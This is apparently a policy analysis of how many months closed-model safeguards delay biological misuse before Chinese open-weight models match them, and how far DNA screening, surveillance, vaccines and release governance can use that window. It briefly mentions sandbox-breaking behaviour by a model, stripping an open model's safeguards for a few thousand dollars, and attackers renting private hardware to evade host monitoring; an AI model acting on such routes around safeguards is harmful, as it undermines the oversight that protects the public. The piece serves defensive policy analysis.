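On 7 August, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% because many had stopped harmless requests, but it kept barring work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Fable 5.2 blocks about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If Fable 5.1 blocked about as often as the loosened Fable 5, Fable 5.2 blocks roughly 9% as many biology requests as Fable 5 did at launch. Anthropic says the newer safeguards are as robust as those of Fable 5.1. For anything Anthropic deliberately unblocked, though, the restrictions stopped buying time on the day it changed the filter, even if no open-weight model had caught up.

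### CB-2 has no start date yet

When it released Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) called its CB-2 decision much less clear than its CB-1 decision, and said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 also fell short of CB-2.

When the CB-2 window opened depends partly on how the threshold is worded. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the threshold used to concern help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Now a model meets it only if it could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, although its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an "updated threshold" for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes to its policy. Under the old wording, one could argue that the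 CB-2 window opened with Mythos 5 in June.

Mythos 5.2, released in November, did somewhat better on the relevant tests. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi's commentary on Anthropic's safety report, describes an exercise in which scientists had 16 hours to produce a research report with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often exaggerated how new an idea was. thezvi agrees that the CB-2 threshold was not crossed, and asks Anthropic to say what result would have crossed it. In an independent review of the September decision, MCNAIR points out that Anthropic relies mostly on tests that need a lot of human labour, and asks for assessments by outside organisations.

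A vague threshold matters because a model can cross it before anyone notices. If the lag is four months and the developer recognises a dangerous ability three months late, only one month is left to act on the warning.

### Adding the lag

Most published estimates count the lag from the public release date, so the end of the window should be calculated from that date. Any earlier private use lengthens the window by making it start sooner. Selected organisations had access to Mythos Preview, which was about as capable as Fable 5, from 7 April. If an open-weight model matches Fable 5 four months after Fable 5's public release, the window ends in October, six months after it began.

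Matching time is the right lag for this purpose, and a release-day lag would usually put the end of the window too early. A forecaster has to use an average or a range and assume that the next match will take about as long as earlier ones. The table uses four lags from the range of published estimates.

| Assumed lag | GPT-5 (7 August 2025) | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (9 June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | December 2025 | October 2026 |
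| 6 months | February 2026 | December 2026 |
| 8 months | April 2026 | February 2027 |
| 9 months | May 2026 | March 2027 |

GPT-5's window has closed, so its column can be checked. On CAISI's general measure, DeepSeek V4 Pro equalled GPT-5 in April 2026, so the window lasted about eight and a half months. Epoch AI's index gives nearly the same date. An estimate of four months would have been more than four months too short.

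The two restrictions that came before GPT-5, on ChatGPT agent and Claude Opus 4, probably bought a similar amount of time. SecureBio's testers found that ChatGPT agent was about as good as o3 on tasks that gained little from searching many sources. Open-weight models passed o3 on Epoch AI's index in January 2026, so the agent's window for such tasks would be about six months. If the agent was as good as GPT-5, its window was about nine months. The window for Claude Opus 4 lasted at most eleven months, until V4 Pro's release, unless V4 Pro is weaker in biology than its general score suggests.

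Chinese open-weight models would match Mythos 5 in October 2026 if they trail by four months, Epoch AI's average for early 2026, and in March 2027 if they trail by nine, the upper forecast from Tom's Hardware. Later results suggest a date near the early end, at least for general ability. On the scale Raschka used, Kimi K3.1 Pro passed Fable 5, the same model as Mythos 5 with more filters, in just under five months. But when Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, it was still well behind Mythos 5 at attacking computer systems.

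Both examples assume that the lag in biology is the same as the general lag. The evidence for that is weak, because biology is only a small part of CAISI's score, CAISI did not test knowledge of biological weapons, and the match with Fable 5 is also based on a general index.

The few biology scores available suggest that Chinese open-weight models trail by about three months on routine laboratory methods and by at least seven and a half months on problems that only a few specialists can solve. Counted from the release of Mythos 5, these lags would end in September 2026 and in late January 2027 or later. A known weapon, the subject of CB-1, probably depends more on published methods, and a new one, the subject of CB-2, more on rare expertise. If so, a CB-1 window would be short and a future CB-2 window longer, but the lags are too uncertain to plan around the difference.

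### What lengthens or shortens the window

Running a published model costs money. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. If each takes one byte, as in Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the weights fill 2,800 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200, one of the chips that CAISI rented to run V4 Pro, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so K3 needs at least 20 of them, and in practice three servers of eight chips each. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour for each chip, the three servers cost $72 an hour, or about $1,700 a day. That would put off a casual user, but a small group with some savings could afford it for a week or two.

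Most people don't need to rent chips, because hosting companies run the large open-weight models and charge by the token. According to SemiAnalysis, one of them, Fireworks, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's programming interface handled at the end of March. DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million tokens of output for V4 Pro when CAISI tested it, so a million words would cost about $5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $40 per million tokens for both models. Hosts can monitor their customers, though, so someone planning an attack might prefer to pay for private hardware.

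The window is longer for someone who has only a home computer, because models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the best closed models by about a year. By that rule, home computers could run models at GPT-5's general level from around August 2026 and will be able to match Fable 5's from around June 2027. The cost of running a model therefore adds a few months to the window for people with little money and almost nothing for anyone else.

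The skill needed to set up a downloaded model adds less delay than it seems to. ChatGPT agent's advantage over o3 came from its search and browsing tools, which are not part of a model's weights. Someone who downloads a model has to connect it to similar tools, but free software does this, including the general-purpose agent that CAISI used in its tests.

Laboratory skill is a bigger obstacle. The biologists who tried ChatGPT agent for OpenAI thought that inexperienced users would still need practical training and judgement, and that the model's mistakes could set back a semi-experienced person by months. The need for skill delays attackers equally whether they use a closed or an open-weight model, so it adds time between the end of the window and any harm without changing the length of the window.

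The window is shorter if users find ways around a closed model's safeguards, or if a rival company sells an equally capable model with weaker ones. The share of dangerous biology prompts refused ranged from under 10% to almost 100% across the 52 models that SecureBio tested. Within three months, refusals by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose by almost 30%, while refusals by GPT-5.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20 fell. A window counted from one company's documents is therefore an upper limit for anyone who can switch to another company's model.

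Access restrictions would no longer delay someone who stole the model's weights, so ASL-3 also includes more than 100 measures to protect them. One limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems. Because the weights are so large, this limit gives staff time to notice someone copying them.

### Why a steady lag never holds a level back for good

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why abilities spread even though the leading developers stay ahead. They write a model's performance *p* as a function of the money *i* that a developer spends on computing power for training:

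p = f(i)

The function f rises over time, because chips do more computation per dollar and better algorithms need less computation for the same result. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Each improvement reduces the money needed for a given performance, which the paper calls the access effect, and raises the performance that a given budget can buy, which it calls the performance effect. The biggest spenders reach every new ability first, and they have moved on to something better by the time smaller developers can afford it.

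The paper's example has large developers, mid-sized developers and individuals with little money reaching a dangerous ability in that order, with individuals waiting until training a model costs next to nothing. If weights are open, individuals get the ability as soon as a mid-sized developer publishes a model that has it. Pilz and colleagues call the spread that follows immediate and irreversible. They advise leading developers to give their weights only to responsible researchers, but a mid-sized developer that catches up can still publish its own.

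If open-weight models always trail closed models by L months, they reach any level of ability that closed models reach at time T by T + L, and anyone can then download it. On Epoch AI's index, the best closed score rises by about 14 points a year, so with a six-month lag, restrictions limit access to the top 7 points. A year later they still cover 7 points, but those are all new, and anyone can download a model with the 7 points they covered before. 80,000 Hours likewise tells readers to expect whatever worries them about the strongest American AI to come from China about six months later.

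Lengthening the lag from six months to nine would give three more months of protection at every later capability level, but it would not undo the release of existing open-weight models. CB-1 is a fixed threshold, so once an open-weight model crosses it, stricter filters on closed models can't restore the protection. Restrictions can then provide more time only at a higher threshold, such as CB-2.

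The delay can also shrink. When a task has a performance ceiling, the leaders stop improving and the others catch up. The paper's example is reading handwritten digits, which software has done with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s. Help for novices in biology could reach such a ceiling if a model already gives all the advice an untrained person can use. Closed models would then get better without becoming more dangerous in a novice's hands, and restricting them would only withhold help that novices could already get from an open-weight model.

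Pilz and colleagues use the term "critical period" for the time between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread to malicious users. They want governments to use this time to build defences. The leading developers could help, since they would still have the stronger models. In cybersecurity, for example, they could find flaws before attackers exploit them with weaker models. Pilz and colleagues are less hopeful about biotechnology, where even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model helped to design.

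## Whether a few months are enough for biological defence

Restrictions on a closed model give defenders roughly three to nine months before people can download a comparable model. No country can build a biological defence from nothing in that time. The United States took 18 months to replace one set of rules on DNA orders and will need another eleven to bring the new ones fully into force. But a few months is long enough to finish work that began earlier, and a stock of masks protects people whichever model an attacker used. People who accept these facts still disagree widely about where governments should put their effort.

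### How long each defence takes

DNA synthesis screening is probably the defence closest to completion. Companies that make custom DNA for laboratories can compare each ordered sequence with a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, check who the customer is, and refuse or report suspicious orders. Many large suppliers already do this voluntarily, so a government that wants to make it compulsory starts with working software and willing companies.

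Even so, American rules on DNA screening have moved slowly. The US government first published voluntary guidance in 2010, and an executive order in 2023 made screening a condition of federal research funding, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025, and in May he gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace the screening framework. More than 400 days later, Senator Ossoff's office (2026) published a letter asking whether a new framework existed. The White House issued one on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats.

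The government will phase the policy in over 340 days, which is longer than a nine-month window. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, 29 months after the president's order. If the science office had met its August 2025 deadline and used the same timetable, the rules would have taken full effect in July 2026. That would have been more than two months after DeepSeek V4 Pro ended the window that opened with GPT-5, but four months before Kimi K3.1 Pro passed Claude Fable 5 on a general index. The White House published its policy one day after Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights.

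Europe is not clearly faster. Britain's October 2024 guidance asks suppliers to screen but does not require it. The European Commission proposed binding duties in December 2025 as part of a wider biotechnology law, and such proposals usually take more than a year to pass the European Parliament and the member states. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) thinks that American rules may spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to follow them.

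The Covid-19 pandemic gives the clearest dates for the other defences. These defences would probably take longer while an AI company is holding back a model that has not yet hurt anyone, because governments would have less money and urgency than they did in the pandemic.

Genetic surveillance means reading the genetic material in samples such as sewage to detect a pathogen early. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention launched a national wastewater programme in September 2020 and added its results to the public Covid dashboard 17 months later, in February 2022. The programme tested for one known virus. To find an unknown pathogen, a laboratory has to sequence everything in the sample, which takes far more sequencing and analysis.

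The 100 Days Mission, which the G7 countries endorsed in June 2021, aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of recognising a new pandemic threat. For Covid-19, it took 326 days from the publication of the virus's genome to the first authorisation of a vaccine tested in a full-scale trial. The hundred days begin with an outbreak, so they can't be compared directly with the lag between closed and open models, even though almost any such lag would be longer. Defenders can use the lag to prepare for that rapid response, for example by testing prototype vaccines against whole families of viruses or reserving factory space. Governments have been working on this since 2021.

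Protective equipment is easier to buy, but large amounts take time. In March 2020, the US health department said it would buy 500 million respirators for the national stockpile over 18 months. 3M, one of the largest manufacturers, had already doubled its output by then, using spare capacity it had kept for an emergency.

Indoor air treatment removes or kills germs through ventilation, filters or ultraviolet light. ASHRAE, the American society of ventilation engineers, took about half a year to write its standard for controlling infectious aerosols, published in mid-2023. The standard helps only once building owners follow it, and refitting a country's schools, hospitals and offices would take many years.

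| Defence | A past lead time | What a window of three to nine months can finish | What it can only start |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA synthesis screening | 29 months from the US order to full effect, 340 days of them for phasing in | Voluntary screening by suppliers that don't yet do it | Binding rules for every buyer |
| Genetic surveillance | 17 months from launch to public national data (US wastewater, 2020 to 2022) | More sampling sites in an existing programme | A network that can recognise unknown pathogens |
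| Vaccines | 326 days from genome to authorisation; the target is 100 | Trial plans and factory contracts | Prototype vaccines for whole virus families |
| Protective equipment | 18 months for 500 million respirators (US plan, 2020) | Orders, and delivery of existing stock to hospitals | A stockpile for all essential workers |
| Indoor air | About half a year to write a standard | A standard, and portable filters in the riskiest rooms | Refitting ordinary buildings |

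The last two columns are a judgement based on those dates, not anyone's published plan. If a defence takes T months and the window lasts L months, work must begin T − L months before the developer releases the closed model. With a six-month window, an 18-month order for masks must be placed a year before the release, and work on a regulation that takes 29 months must begin almost two years before. If the window grew from six months to nine, as it might if VOA's sources are right that American chip controls will delay the next Chinese models, work could start only three months later.

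A late defence still has value. Attackers need time to gain laboratory skill and open-weight models improve gradually, so the danger doesn't all appear when the lag ends. But a dangerous ability may be public for months before the defence against it is finished.

### Preparing while the window is open

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, gave the idea of using the lag to prepare its best-known name in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She calls the time between a frontier model and its freely available equivalent an "adaptation buffer". Like Pilz and colleagues, she starts from the observation that any fixed level of ability gets cheaper to reach each year. Governments can therefore track the frontier, where only a few companies can afford to work, but they can't stop a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make a known pathogen, from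 spreading.

Toner compares controlling dangerous AI with controlling nuclear weapons. If the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She thinks a permanent effort to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands would likewise become more intrusive and less effective every year. She does not oppose delay, and would lengthen the buffer by pushing back the date when an ability becomes widely available and by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier.

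Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) make a similar but more general case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They argue that limiting which AI systems companies build and who can use them gets harder as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. They therefore want governments to also work on adaptation, which they define as reducing the harm expected from a given AI ability once it has spread to a given extent.

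Forecasting may be the more powerful of Toner's two levers. She cites OpenAI's February 2025 safety report for Deep Research, which said the company's models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. She concluded that the buffer for that ability had already begun. In April 2026, 14 months after OpenAI's warning, Anthropic judged that a model had probably crossed its own similar threshold. Seven months later, K3.1 Pro passed Fable 5 on a general index. Defenders therefore had about 21 months from the warning, more than twice as long as a nine-month window, which is enough for several entries in the table above but not all.

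The United States spent much of those 21 months without a working screening framework. This is the strongest objection to Toner's argument, because a buffer only helps if someone uses it, and governments rarely respond to a forecast as they would to an outbreak. OpenAI's warning was also hedged, and companies have given several like it. A finance ministry deciding in February 2025 whether to spend billions on masks could reasonably have asked for better evidence. The laboratory trial with mid-2025 models, which found that they gave novices little or no help, would have seemed to support waiting.

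Toner says that making the most of a buffer will take "multiple ambitious, large-scale projects with a real sense of urgency", and that she doesn't like our chances if AI advances so quickly that several new kinds of misuse arrive within a few years. Her examples for biology include DNA screening, broad-spectrum vaccines, stocks of protective equipment and disease monitoring, which she offers as a sketch because she is not a biosecurity expert. Nearly all of these could be started in a few months but not finished.

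Some people hope that defenders could make up the time by using the stronger closed model against attackers who have only the weaker open one. Toner expects this to work in some cases. It suits cyber defence better than biological defence, because a model that finds a software flaw can help fix it the same day, while people must still test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine that a model designs.

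### Governing the release

If a few months are not enough, one response is to try to control when models become downloadable, or at least to find out immediately what they can do. The reason to try, according to SecureBio, is that strong safeguards on closed models offer little security while capable, permissive open-weight models are available. SecureBio does not propose rules for releasing models, but the way it sorts its test questions is a possible starting point. It lists 249 that a model should refuse to answer for anyone and 149 that it should answer only for verified researchers. A developer can't limit answers to verified researchers in a model that anyone can download, so a rule that kept those 149 answers from the general public would have to keep them out of the weights.

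The most concrete American proposal, in CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026), asks the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. By June 2026 the department had published only three, all weeks or months late. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, which has the same author as the CNAS report, describes one of the delays. CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the department then held the results for months because its leaders could not decide what to do with them. The article estimates that $60 million a year would pay for regular testing.

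CAISI has become faster at assessing new models. It finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after Z.ai published the weights (CAISI, 2026). CAISI and the British institute published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 a week after Moonshot announced the model.

A 72-hour assessment gives defenders no extra time once a model's weights are public. It is more useful when a developer sells access to a model before publishing the weights. Moonshot waited twelve days with K3.1 Pro, and Z.ai two weeks with GLM-5.3, so an assessment within three days would have come out while the weights were still private. The developer could then have delayed publication or removed some of the model's knowledge, although nothing would have obliged it to. The assessment would also have to cover biology. CAISI's published reports on Chinese models concentrate on cyberattack, software, science and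 mathematics, and a fast report on those subjects would be of little use to a public health agency.

CNAS is right to ask whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold rather than how far it trails. It warns that policy based on rankings "breeds complacency when the U.S. lead grows and defeatism when the gap narrows". For biological defence, the lag is useful only for predicting when the trailing model will cross that threshold.

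In August 2026 the White House seemed to go the other way. The Standard's *White House spares Chinese developed open weight AI models* cites a Bloomberg report that officials had told leading American AI companies the government would not test Chinese open-weight models under its new safety framework. The report concerns only testing under that framework, which Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) describes as a voluntary arrangement for companies to submit closed models for government review before release. According to Axios, the framework also says that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release. The White House does not plan to publish the text, so these details rest on reporting.

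The arrangement was never likely to cover a company such as Moonshot, which has little reason to seek the US government's favour. It also did not stop CAISI from testing Chinese models after their release. NIST, CAISI's parent body, went on to assess GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released later that month. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) also reports that officials told companies at the same meeting that they might extend the framework to open-weight models. So the August decision left a gap in a voluntary programme but did not end US testing of Chinese models.

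The administration had considered going much further, with sanctions and trade bans on Chinese open-weight models, but backed off after technology companies objected, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. By November officials were discussing a milder requirement that American companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters story in Hindustan Times. Disclosure might make companies reluctant to use the models, but it would have no effect on a person running a private copy.

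The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint report on 20 November. Its foreword rejects the assumption that Chinese models remain safely six months behind in critical areas of national security, "particularly cybersecurity". The foreword cites GLM-5.3 and says that anyone can strip the model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Rejecting the six-month assumption is fair for building attacks from known flaws, where GLM-5.3 trailed by about four to five months. The best evidence for specialist biology points to a lag of more than seven months, so the committees' warning can't be applied there without further testing.

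A ban would also do little for biological security because, as the Just Security article points out, it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. The article instead recommends testing the models and using the evidence to restrict which ones American firms may host. That would protect businesses from insecure software, and it might hinder casual attackers, since running the largest models on private hardware is expensive. But hosting companies outside the United States would still sell cheap access.

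Only Beijing could stop a Chinese company from publishing a model, and it may be moving that way for its own reasons. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes an emerging policy under which companies could release basic models freely, the government would review frontier models for security, and the most sensitive models would stay inside China. CNAS (2026) cites a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models, with options that included barring public release. If Beijing did this, the open-weight lag would grow without any treaty. But a ministry worried about foreign access may care more about losing a commercial advantage than about pathogens, and could allow the release of a model with strong biological capabilities if it had little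 commercial value.

Proposals for an agreement between the United States and China are fairly modest. In *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, published by the Pacific Forum, a policy institute in Hawaii, Goldsmith argues that the danger from open models is not confined to one state, so both governments gain from reducing it. He recommends that they share intelligence on people who build harmful biological models and adopt common standards for screening the work that private laboratories take on, but he does not propose a limit on publishing weights.

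Goldsmith also gives a reason to doubt that a stricter agreement would hold. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 with no means of verification, and past violations have gone unpunished. Unofficial talks are easier to arrange. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* grew out of a dialogue between American and Chinese experts that has run since 2019, and it considers whether the two governments could coordinate against misuse by non-state actors.

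An agreement on releases would also work only if every capable developer kept to it. CNAS counts at least seven Chinese companies with formidable models, and American developers publish weights too. If one company in either country published a comparable model, the others' restraint would no longer protect anyone.

### What restrictions would cost

Many American companies think that limiting open-weight models would do more harm than good. They make their case in an open letter that Nvidia's chief executive promoted in July 2026, reproduced in full in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it. Anthropic is not among them, but Google and OpenAI are, and both restrict biological requests on their own closed models.

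The signatories argue that open weights let a small business or a university build on an advanced model without paying for the most expensive one, keep customers from depending on a single supplier, and spread the benefits of AI beyond a few companies. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer can't control a model after releasing it, but say that "the right response to this risk is not to prohibit open weights". They want outsiders to be able to examine models and repair their weaknesses, and they say that closed models can also be breached or fail in ways outsiders never see.

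The signatories' main security argument is that when attackers have advanced AI, defenders need models of similar strength. Their example is cybersecurity, and they do not discuss biology. The argument is strong for cybersecurity, because a hospital with a capable model can search its own software for flaws before a criminal does. But a hospital can't protect its patients from a virus by running a better model. Open weights might still help vaccine researchers whose questions a closed model's filters block, and Anthropic has admitted that its filters stopped many harmless requests. Many signatories sell chips, hosting or products built on open models, so they have a commercial interest in defending open weights, and Anthropic has one in opposing them.

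In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed judging an open model by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools such as a search engine. They asked researchers to name the threat, establish the existing risk and defences, and then measure what the open model adds. They found that the studies of biological risk available at the time fell short, mostly because researchers had not compared a model's answers with what the internet already offered. The NTIA's *Policy Approaches*, part of a US government review of open weights from the same year, discusses requiring approval before a developer publishes weights and notes that this could raise the barrier to making biological weapons. The review concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions and that the government should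 keep watching.

Researchers have since run the comparison, with mixed results. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues supports Kapoor and Bommasani's scepticism about the models of their day, while AISI's study of written protocols is evidence against it. Marginal risk also changes with each generation of models, so a developer's next open-weight model may be harmful even if its last one was not.

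Once a comparable model is public, releasing another adds little risk, so each new release looks harmless next to the last. The release that matters is the first to cross a threshold of dangerous capability, and nobody can identify it in time unless someone tests the model before its weights are published. Early testing is therefore more valuable to people who oppose restrictions than their rhetoric implies, because results showing that a model adds little risk would be their best defence.

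The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* warns that controls on published AI models would be harder to enforce than controls on nuclear weapons. Nuclear controls took a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and they were at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. Using a published AI model requires no comparable material.

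The Counterfactual's *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* (2026) tries to meet these objections by making most of its proposed interventions conditional. The US government would take these steps only if standard tests showed that open-weight models posed an unacceptable biological risk, and the author hopes that better safeguards will make most of them unnecessary. This answers the charge of acting without evidence, but a government that waits for a model to fail the test will usually be testing a model that people can already download.

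### The physical steps

Many biosecurity specialists would rather control the materials needed to make a biological weapon than the models. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* calls companies that synthesise DNA and RNA "one of the few chokepoints between digital biological know-how and actual biological capability". In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined biosecurity figures from both political sides in an open letter asking the United States to require screening of synthesis orders. Screening works the same way whether the customer got the idea from a closed model, an open one or a textbook, so its value doesn't depend on the size of the lag.

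The November policy strengthens the screening of synthetic DNA. People who receive federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, which have to screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of a DNA sequence) with software that NIST has verified. Benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA inside a laboratory, may run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy describes the progress as "screening moving from voluntary to verified", according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of reporting in the journal *Science*.

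However, the policy covers only people who take federal money, and someone planning an attack has no reason to apply for a grant. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hopes it will push suppliers to screen all their customers, which would make it harder for a skilled person working alone to get dangerous DNA. NTI is less confident that suppliers with only private buyers will do this, because they have little reason to bear the cost. Esvelt also notes that a supplier can't see what a customer has bought elsewhere. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the policy does not cover synthesisers already in laboratories, and that there are many ways to alter DNA without synthesis. She calls screening one tool among several and wants more money for vaccines and hospitals.

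AI progress will also make screening harder. Today's software flags sequences that resemble known dangerous ones, but a model might one day design a harmful sequence that resembles none of them, so NTI wants NIST to test screeners against AI-designed sequences. Screeners will need regular updates as models improve. NIST's new duties also depend on funding that Congress has not guaranteed. According to *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act*, from Senator Cotton's office, the Senate bill describes screening as a stopgap while the government develops a broader biosecurity system.

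The other physical steps are hard to monitor too. The Counterfactual describes an illegal laboratory in a Las Vegas house that police and the FBI raided in January 2026. The same man had run a laboratory in Reedley, California, where officials had found thousands of vials, some possibly containing dangerous pathogens. The authorities had known of a possible Las Vegas connection since 2023, but they found the second site only after a separate tip three years later. An unlicensed laboratory is not a weapons programme, but this one stayed hidden for years after the authorities had a lead, which suggests that inspection is no easy substitute for screening.

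Closing the gap for private buyers will take a law. Senators Cotton and Klobuchar have a bill in the Senate, and the House has a narrower one. NTI wants Congress to merge the two, pass the merged bill early in 2027, and give the Commerce Department a year to write the rules. On that schedule, every American supplier would face binding rules some time in 2028. If open-weight models lag by nine months, the public would have a model as strong as Mythos 5 more than a year before that.

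An American law would still not cover China, which has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, and a buyer refused by one company can try another abroad. ChinaTalk therefore wants the two governments to include screening in their talks on AI. It argues that neither side has a strong reason to object, since DNA companies would bear the cost rather than AI developers, and that each side could check the other's compliance more easily than it could check a promise about models. Goldsmith similarly proposes common laboratory standards. Both started from the danger of open-weight AI, but they mostly ask Beijing to control biological materials.
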